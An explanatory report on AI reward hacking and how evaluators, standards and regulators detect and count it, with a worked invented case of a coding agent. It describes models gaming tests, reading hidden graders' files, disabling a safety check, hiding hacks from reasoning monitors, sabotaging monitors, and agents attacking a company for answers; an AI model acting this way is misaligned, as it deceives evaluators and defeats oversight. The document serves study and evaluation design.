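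CAISI's study of cheating came in early December, six months after METR's June post. NIST's background page quotes METR's description of the behaviour. It dates METR's observation to January, but the quoted words come from the June post.

CAISI's staff ran their own evaluations, so they could look for the same behaviour in the transcripts. ISO's committee had no test results of its own to search, and it had to agree on a text with national standards bodies.

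### Two international reports

Research findings also reach governments through summary reports. Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report 2026, which came out on 3 February. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), it drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN. Its findings were to inform a summit in India later that month.

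The International AI Safety Report defines reward hacking as finding unintended shortcuts that score well in training or evaluation but don't achieve the intended goal. It discusses reward hacking under loss of control, among signs that models can undermine oversight. It warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result, though this warning fits sandbagging better than specification gaming.

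In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) put reward hacking in a different category, "Specification & Validation", as a result of optimizing rigidly for the literal specification instead of the user's true intent. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to this research agenda, including staff of the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. The agenda categorizes reward hacking differently even though Bengio was on its steering committee and it is meant to complement the International AI Safety Report.

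The Singapore glossary distinguishes verification from validation, as safety engineers do, which draws attention to the objective. One of the agenda's examples is a chatbot that learns to pander to its users' opinions because its training rewarded their approval. Casper and Mindermann suggest research on systems that treat a person's goal as uncertain and try to learn it, but they acknowledge that people's preferences can be incomplete or change.

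Both placements are defensible. Dharna and colleagues point out that a flawed reward generally needs replacing, while a loophole in the environment needs repairing, but they describe the boundary between the two as "necessarily fuzzy". An assessor following the Singapore agenda would question the CoastRunners score immediately, while one following the International AI Safety Report would be better prepared for agents that fake their activity logs.

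Both reports also contain findings from a March 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI on monitoring reasoning models. The paper showed that a model's written reasoning sometimes explicitly mentions a hack, and that penalizing such reasoning can lead the model to hide the hack.

| Finding | Research published | Official or international text | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can game a badly chosen reward | June 2016 | TR 5469, January 2024 | 7 years 7 months |
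| Penalizing visible cheating can hide it | March 2025 | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | 11 months |
| Models may announce a hack in their reasoning | March 2025 | Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | 16 months |
| Leading models cheat on evaluators' tests | June 2025 | CAISI's study, December 2025 | 6 months |

The EU's code of practice may have followed the research even more quickly. Its example of training that makes bad behaviour harder to identify appeared in July 2025, four months after the paper, though the drafters may have had another source. Signatories have to act on the code, whereas neither international report contains anything an assessor could enforce.

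### Telling a model not to cheat

CAISI advises evaluators to state the rules clearly in the prompt, and in their October 2026 guide on incidents, the US agencies ask operators for clear instructions. METR had tested this kind of advice on o3 in June 2025 by adding one of four instructions to a machine learning task, running each version 20 times, and counting how often the model's first response described a plan to reward hack. Rogero reproduces the results.

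| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the code will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With 20 runs, a measured rate of 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. The experiment is therefore too small to rank the instructions or rule out a modest benefit, but it shows that none of them came close to stopping o3. The model did not seem confused about the rules. When METR asked o3 whether one of its reward hacking plans matched the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times.

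A one-week project published by BlueDot repeated the experiment on a small scale. The model o3 reward hacked in all ten runs, and clearer instructions did not help. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced this to three runs in ten. The drop is probably not due to chance, but the result comes from one task, and the project's author calls the remedy "brittle".

Later models have responded better to instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the exploit available in each of their eight settings. This reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed before. The rate fell almost to zero in a sales task where a model could meet its quota by logging an invalid sale. It fell much less in coding tasks where one of the tests was deliberately wrong.

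The researchers also tried giving models a way out of impossible tasks, such as a command for giving up. This greatly reduced gaming by models from OpenAI and xAI, but the other models gamed as much as before or slightly more.

These instructions were unusually specific because the researchers knew which exploit they had left open. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect smaller benefits in real use, where nobody knows every exploit. Rogero also reports that models sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it in their reasoning. He adds that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of one METR benchmark.

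CAISI's advice on prompts is more useful for defining cheating than for preventing it. Banning a specific trick works better than telling a model to be honest, but evaluators usually have to read transcripts before they know which trick to ban.

### Closing loopholes and making tasks harder

CAISI's advice to close loopholes has much stronger support. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models realistic tasks that they could solve either honestly or by taking shortcuts. In one task, o3 was supposed to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, but it found a grader's file that already listed them and copied the list. After Thaman removed access to the folder containing that file, o3 did the work honestly.

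A package of such repairs reduced the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, averaged over all models and tasks, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. METR's results are consistent with this. Reward hacking by o3 was more than 43 times as common on a set of tasks where it could see the entire scoring function as on another set, though METR notes that the first set may also have been harder.

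Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts, for instance by adding data and decoys or tightening time and memory limits. A successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models exploited the harder tasks more often, including two that had never exploited the standard ones.

| Model | Exploit rate on standard tasks | Exploit rate on harder tasks |
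|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Either Claude result could be due to chance on its own. But if harder tasks made no difference and each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 13 rising together would be 1 in 8,192. The exploit rate also rose sharply when tasks had five linked steps. The fifth step was the first that the grader judged by criteria the agent couldn't check for itself.

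An assessor should therefore not assume that a model with a clean record on easy tasks will behave well on difficult ones. The attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern, since the agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. CAISI's three main recommendations do not include testing for cheating at several levels of difficulty. They appeared five months before Thaman's paper, so a revision could add such testing.

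Repairs also have limits, because agents may look for new workarounds. Rogero describes coding agents that tried other commands after their developers, the Qwen team, blocked certain actions on the software site GitHub. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) compares this to regulatory arbitrage in financial markets, where closing one gap moves the activity to another. Thaman's agents had no internet access, so they had fewer places to look for workarounds.

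### Reading transcripts, and training on what they reveal

CAISI recommends using AI tools to help review transcripts. METR compared such a tool with a simpler method, inspecting unusually high scores, on a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The inspection found three cheating runs and the AI reviewer found four, but they had only two runs in common. If the two methods miss cases independently, a standard estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five METR found. The counts are tiny, but they favour using both methods, since each found cheating that the other missed.

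Reviewers can't rely on a model's reasoning to reveal every exploit. Where Thaman could see the reasoning, 72 per cent of exploits came with an explicit rationale, often about saving time. Someone reviewing only the reasoning would miss the other 28 per cent. Thaman's automatic classifier examined actions instead, and a manual check of 50 runs it had passed found no missed exploits, though a sample of that size can't exclude a miss rate of up to about 6 per cent.

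Developers might want to train a model to avoid whatever a reviewer catches. METR warned in 2025 that this could teach models to cheat in ways the reviewer can't detect, and Google later documented an example. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

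- hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent;
- features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common;
- the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the associated features, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would report a 61 per cent improvement, even though the number of unmentioned hacks had roughly quadrupled.

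In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty is the likely cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The warning in the International AI Safety Report has thus held up well. CAISI's recommendations are for evaluators and don't cover what developers should do about the cheating evaluators find. METR suggests repairing the scoring function when a monitor catches an exploit, instead of punishing the model.

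### A separate reward is still a proxy

One of TR 5469's two countermeasures is a separate reward function, trained in advance. Language model developers have long done something similar, often training one model to score another's answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that answers that score well early in training are usually better, but further optimization shifts the model toward answers that raise the learned score while lowering true quality. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite detailed studies of this over-optimization from 2023, shortly before ISO published its report.

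A learned reward can pass inspection and still fail, as in the factory camera example. Suppose safety staff label the camera's recordings correctly, and the resulting reward function correctly scores 999 of every 1,000 ways of moving the camera. It gives the highest score to the remaining one, a rapid flicker between two areas. An assessor who checks 100 movements at random has a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing the flicker. A training process that tries 5,000 random movements and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 99.3 per cent chance of selecting it.

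OpenAI encountered a harmless version of this problem. According to Rogero, the company trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and the reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned creatures such as goblins. The models trained on it learned to mention such creatures more often. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of their outputs, and the new models also mentioned creatures unusually often.

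More training against the same reward does not correct such errors. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted the 2017 gridworld tests for language models. Training directly on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and the hidden measure of safety, because the models settled on strategies that already earned high reward before they discovered safer ones. This supports TR 5469's note that convergence in training does not guarantee quality.

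The reward hacking clause's advice on a separate reward function is much less complete. It doesn't include limiting how strongly developers optimize against that function, or checking the function again on the behaviour that training produces. Both would be sensible additions to the successor, TS 22440, as would a reference to combining several reward models, which one of the 2023 studies found can reduce over-optimization.

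### When gaming spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models that learned to reward hack while training on coding tasks. According to Rogero, the models also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so an assessor who only chatted with such a model could easily conclude that the problem was gone.

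The wording of the training prompts mattered considerably. In "inoculation prompting", developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that hacks isn't rewarded for defying its instructions. Nobody fully understands why this works, and later research found gaps in the method. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it as one of several defences.

Developers who use this method permit cheating in training prompts, while CAISI tells evaluators to forbid it in test prompts. These practices are compatible because they serve different purposes. But an assessor who found permission to cheat in a developer's training records might mistake a safety measure for negligence.

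This research gives regulators a reason to care about small exploits in training, but its main finding has had little influence on the documents. The Singapore agenda lists both reward hacking and sabotage as results of rigid optimization, without mentioning that learning to reward hack can lead to sabotage. A shortcut in a training task still looks too minor for the EU's code, and the October guide's advice on recovery covers containment but not the reward.

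### The case for waiting

Standards committees have good reasons not to turn every new result into a requirement. The International AI Safety Report cited early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flawed feedback. By September 2026, Rogero had listed two studies that mostly supported this, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third that found the opposite. If a standard had based its testing requirements on the early evidence, assessors might now be testing the wrong models. A rule based only on METR's experiment with o3 would have dismissed instructions that work fairly well on some later models.

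Researchers also disagree about what to count. METR counted agents' attempts to read nonexistent answers as reward hacking, though it acknowledged that such attempts might not be cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. A committee that set a maximum rate would first have to settle these questions.

The evidence is also thinner than the number of papers suggests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rated the evidence on reward hacking a "consistent weak positive signal", based on two studies. In one of them, models trained on increasingly gameable tasks later rewrote their own reward functions, but in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The main doubt raised in the review is whether models would do such things under natural conditions.

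Casper and Mindermann describe a general "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for clear evidence can lead to neglect. For specification gaming, the case for waiting is strongest with fixed thresholds and mandatory remedies, and much weaker with disclosure. Even if researchers never agree on a taxonomy, a developer can state what it rewarded, whether the agent could reach the scorer, and what happened after it closed a loophole.

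The doubt about natural conditions has also weakened somewhat since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked a real company to get test answers, although they lacked some of the usual safeguards. ISO's committee waited but still did not have settled evidence, since TR 5469 cites none for either of its countermeasures.

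## One coding agent assessed under each framing

Suppose a company that makes packaging machines is considering a coding agent to maintain its open-source control software. It tests the agent on 200 old bugs that its engineers have already fixed, and the agent passes 120 of these tasks. This is an invented case with invented numbers. Reviewers read the transcripts of the 120 passes and find that the agent gained 18 of them by gaming:

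- In 8 passes, it looked up the published fix online. It had permission to use the internet, but its instructions forbade looking up fixes.
- In 3 passes, it read the hidden tests in the grader's folder. Its instructions forbade this too, and the company had given it access only to the source code, although nobody had locked the folder.
- In 7 passes, it wrote code to suit the visible tests or disabled a failing check. No rule mentioned either.

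The agent therefore broke a stated rule in 11 passes, and in 3 of them it also exceeded its permissions. One of the checks it disabled was part of a machine's emergency stop. The company never installed any of the repairs, and nobody was harmed.

The unlocked folder is realistic. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench answer that someone had accidentally included in a configuration file.

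### What each assessor records

| Assessor | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics reviewer | Are the purpose and the oversight plan acceptable? | Yes, with no count |
| Quality tester | How many tasks did the agent pass? | 120 of 200, or 60% |
| Functional safety assessor | Does the repaired code serve a safety function? | 1 unacceptable repair |
| Competition authority | Did the agent weaken competition? | Nothing to examine |
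| Assessor using the EU code | Could the behaviour contribute to a systemic risk? | A tendency to note, but no systemic risk |
| Measurement reviewer | How many passes show the ability under test? | 102 of 200, or 51% (48% if reviewers miss a quarter of the gaming) |
| Evaluator with a rule-based definition | How many passes broke a stated rule? | 11 |
| Security auditor | How many passes went beyond the agent's permissions? | 3 |
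| Incident responder using the US agencies' guide | How many actions significantly breached the company's limits? | 0 to 11, depending on what counts as significant |
| Lawyer applying an incident law | How many events caused reportable harm? | 0 |

The ethics reviewer reads that the agent will repair faults and that an engineer will approve each repair once its tests pass. But all 18 gamed repairs passed their tests, so the engineer would have had no warning.

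The functional safety assessor looks first at what the code does. She rejects the repair that disabled the emergency-stop check, and would do so even if the agent had made an honest mistake. The other 17 gamed passes, including the 3 that worry the security auditor, concern her only if they affect a safety function.

A published audit can report several of these counts at once. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on long engineering tasks. Language models reviewed all 2,912 runs, and people checked every finding included in the counts. They found an attempted exploit in 38 runs (1.3 per cent). Only 8 of these had earned any reward, which the researchers set to zero. In 2 of the 8, both from a task on writing fast code for a graphics chip, the agent had kept scratch memory outside the workspace that the task declared. The researchers did not measure how much this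 had contributed to the score. They also listed 11 borderline cases that they did not count, and recorded ambiguous specification gaming separately, so readers who prefer another definition can recount.

In that audit, 30 of the 38 gaming attempts earned nothing. The packaging company's reviewers read only the passes. An evaluator who counts attempts, as the UK's AISI does, would also have to read the 80 failures.

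### How much gaming the reviewers miss

The 48 per cent figure comes from a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, the same one used in the earlier calculation for AISI's monitor. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges, argues that evaluators who know their judge's miss rate should use it to correct their results, not just report it alongside them. People confirmed all 18 cases, so there are no false alarms to subtract. If reviewers catch three-quarters of the gaming, the true number of gamed passes is about 18 / 0.75 = 24. That leaves 96 honest passes out of 200, or 48 per cent.

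A miss rate of one quarter is reasonable for coding tasks, though measured rates vary. METR (2025) built a set of labelled transcripts to test how well AI monitors detect reward hacking and sandbagging. The best monitors caught 80 to 90 per cent of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the good ones. METR warns that many of its prompted examples were obvious, so monitors may do worse on subtler behaviour. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four AI judges on 1,577 coding samples. The judges caught 67 to 87 per cent of the reward hacking. At those rates, the company's corrected pass rate would be between 47 and 50 per cent.

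Reviewers do better when the task is simple. *EvilGenie* (2025) used short programming problems, and GPT-5 missed no known case on the unambiguous problems. Many judges missed cases on a problem that contained an incorrect test, and according to the paper, detection is likely to be harder in large code bases like the company's.

The company's reviewers could have missed a much larger share of the gaming. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues used an AI agent that groups and compares similar transcripts. The agent found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4 per cent), about four times the rate in earlier audits. Those audits covered different runs, so the comparison doesn't measure their miss rate. But if the company's reviewers had caught only a quarter of the gaming, there would be 72 gamed passes and the honest pass rate would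 be 24 per cent.

Even when the miss rate is known, the number of gamed passes remains uncertain. If reviewers have a 75 per cent chance of catching each gamed pass and they find 18, the true total could be anywhere from 19 to 31, which would put the corrected pass rate between 44.5 and 50.5 per cent.

False alarms matter too. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 18 of 24 gamed passes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of 96 honest ones, or about 5. If the company excluded all 23 flagged runs without checking them, it would report a pass rate of 48.5 per cent, almost exactly right, but it would have accused the agent of gaming 5 honest passes and overlooked 6 gamed ones. These errors would not matter much to a measurement reviewer, but a security auditor needs to know which runs to investigate.

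A person still needs to check the verdicts of two AI judges, even when the judges agree. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 93.6 per cent of runs. People then labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases, and their labels matched the judges' verdict in only 18 of the 23 cases where the judges agreed.

### Deducted passes and honest ability

The measurement reviewer counts every gamed pass as a failure, as METR usually does, so the 51 per cent figure probably understates what the agent could do without gaming.

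Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* indicates how large the difference could be. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own models. Across 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, Cursor found that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63 per cent of its successes. Excluding those successes would reduce its score from 87.1 to about 32 per cent. But when Cursor removed the repository's history and restricted internet access, the model still scored 73.0 per cent. If it again solved every task it had first solved without retrieving the fix, it also solved about three-quarters of the tasks for which it had retrieved one.

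If the same share applied to the company's agent, it would solve about 13 of the 18 tasks legitimately, for a pass rate of 57.5 per cent. The share may be lower for the 7 passes where the agent fitted its code to the tests or disabled a check, since it never had a real fix in those cases. Measuring the actual rate would require a rerun with the loopholes closed.

### Reading a sample

An assessor may not have time to read all 120 passes. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), which sets out shared practice from the UK's AISI, CAISI, METR and others, suggests combining random samples with strategic ones, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps.

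If the assessor reads 20 of the 120 passes at random, on average 3 will be gamed, and the chance of seeing no gaming is only 3 per cent. But the chance of missing all 3 permission breaches is 58 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one breach, the assessor would have to read 76 passes. The security auditor can avoid this by searching a log of opened files for the grader's folder, which would find all 3 breaches almost immediately.

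Dubois and colleagues also recommend sampling the runs that an automatic reviewer has cleared, because otherwise nobody can measure how many cases it misses. In their example they checked a quarter of the data, but they say the right sample size is still an open question. For the packaging company, a quarter might be too little. If 6 of the 102 cleared passes are gamed and a person reads 25 of them at random, there is an 18 per cent chance that the person will find none and wrongly conclude that the reviewer is perfect. Including the runs the reviewer was least confident about would help.

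### The same conduct under different facts

Now suppose the agent does the same things, but the company has written no rules, has given it permission to read every folder, or has kept no transcripts.

| Assessor | Original facts | No written rules | Wider permissions | No transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality tester | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Functional safety assessor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Measurement reviewer | 51% | 51% | 51% | 56.5% to 60% |
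| Rule-based evaluator | 11 | 0 | 11 | Unknown |
| Security auditor | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 with a separate access log, otherwise unknown |
| Incident responder | 0 to 11 | 0 to 3, or more if unwritten limits count | 0 to 11 | Unknown |
| Lawyer applying an incident law | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ethics reviewer's answer stays the same throughout unless the oversight plan promised written rules or transcripts.

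Without written rules, the rule-based count falls from 11 to 0, unless the evaluator's definition also covers actions outside the task's scope. The measurement reviewer still gets 51 per cent but probably has to do more work, since CAISI found that clearer rules reduced false positives in its own reviews.

Rules that are too broad inflate the rule-based count. CAISI's agents used the internet mostly to install software packages, which is usually legitimate. If the company had banned all internet use and the agent had installed packages in 30 of its honest passes, the count would have risen from 11 to 41. CAISI therefore advises evaluators to state "all and only the rules" they intend to enforce.

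Wider permissions reduce the security auditor's count to 0, because the agent is now allowed to open the grader's folder. A company could get a clean permissions audit by giving its agents access to everything, which would make the company less secure. The rule-based count stays at 11 because the instructions still forbid reading the hidden tests.

Without transcripts, the measurement reviewer has only the scores and the final code. From the code, the reviewer may find the 7 passes that relied on disabled checks or on logic written for the tests, which would lower the pass rate to 56.5 per cent. The reviewer is unlikely to spot the other 11, because a repair copied from the published fix looks like a good repair. The functional safety assessor can still find the disabled emergency-stop check by reading or testing the code.

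An AI judge without transcripts can appear to detect faults when it can't. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a judge that saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply. The judge flagged 34 to 76 per cent of runs with faults that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often. When it saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it told the two apart perfectly. It did worse when it saw every step but had to judge only the reply, so reviewers need instructions to check the steps as well as access to them.

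### The smallest common record

Five sets of records would let all these assessors judge the same run:

- the agent's purpose, oversight plan and instructions, including any files that the people running the test gave it;
- the permissions it had when the run began;
- every command and its output, the files the agent created, and a log of file and network access that the agent can't edit;
- the final code, the original score and the intended fix for each task;
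- a note of what each repaired component does, where the code went afterward and whether it caused harm.

Stein and colleagues examined the top entry on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line. The entry's developers had given the agent a file that contained correct answers. When the researchers replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the score fell from 81.8 to 71.7 per cent and the entry dropped to 14th place. The developers were cheating, but an assessor without access to the file's text could have blamed the agent or noticed nothing.

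Assessors also need the files that the agent creates. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), an AI judge flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which human auditors had found cheating. The run it missed depended on a script that was missing from the record, so a better judge would probably have missed it too.

The list leaves out the agent's written reasoning. METR found that access to reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, because the evidence is usually in the code or commands. Cole and colleagues did not require an agent's stated reasoning to count an exploit, since models reveal very different amounts of it. An assessor who also wants to detect sandbagging should add the reasoning, because METR found that it helped a great deal with that task.

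Most of the cost would be people's time. If an average transcript has 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), all 200 transcripts would take up roughly 80 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. If three models review each of the 120 passes, as in CAISI's system, they read 36 million tokens, which costs $108 at an assumed $3 per million. A person then checks the 23 flagged runs and 25 of the cleared ones. At half an hour per run and $100 an hour, that takes 24 hours and costs $2,400. Reading all 120 passes by hand would cost $6,000.

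Rerunning the 18 gamed tasks would cost about $4,200 at the highest average price per attempt in OWE-Bench, where averages ranged from $1.37 to $234.63 depending on the model. Those tasks had time limits of 4 to 18 hours, and most bug repairs are much shorter.

Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than money. Transcripts can contain private code or customers' data, and published solutions can end up in a future model's training data. CAISI suggests sharing solutions only on request, and sharing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks when evaluators need to keep the rest secret. But an outside auditor who received 20 of the company's passes would probably see no permission breach, so the company should share the full access log even if it withholds most transcripts.

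The instructions and permissions are the cheapest records to keep, but the company has to save them before the run starts. Months later, it can still pay for another review or rerun a task, but it may be unable to prove what the agent was allowed to do during the original run.
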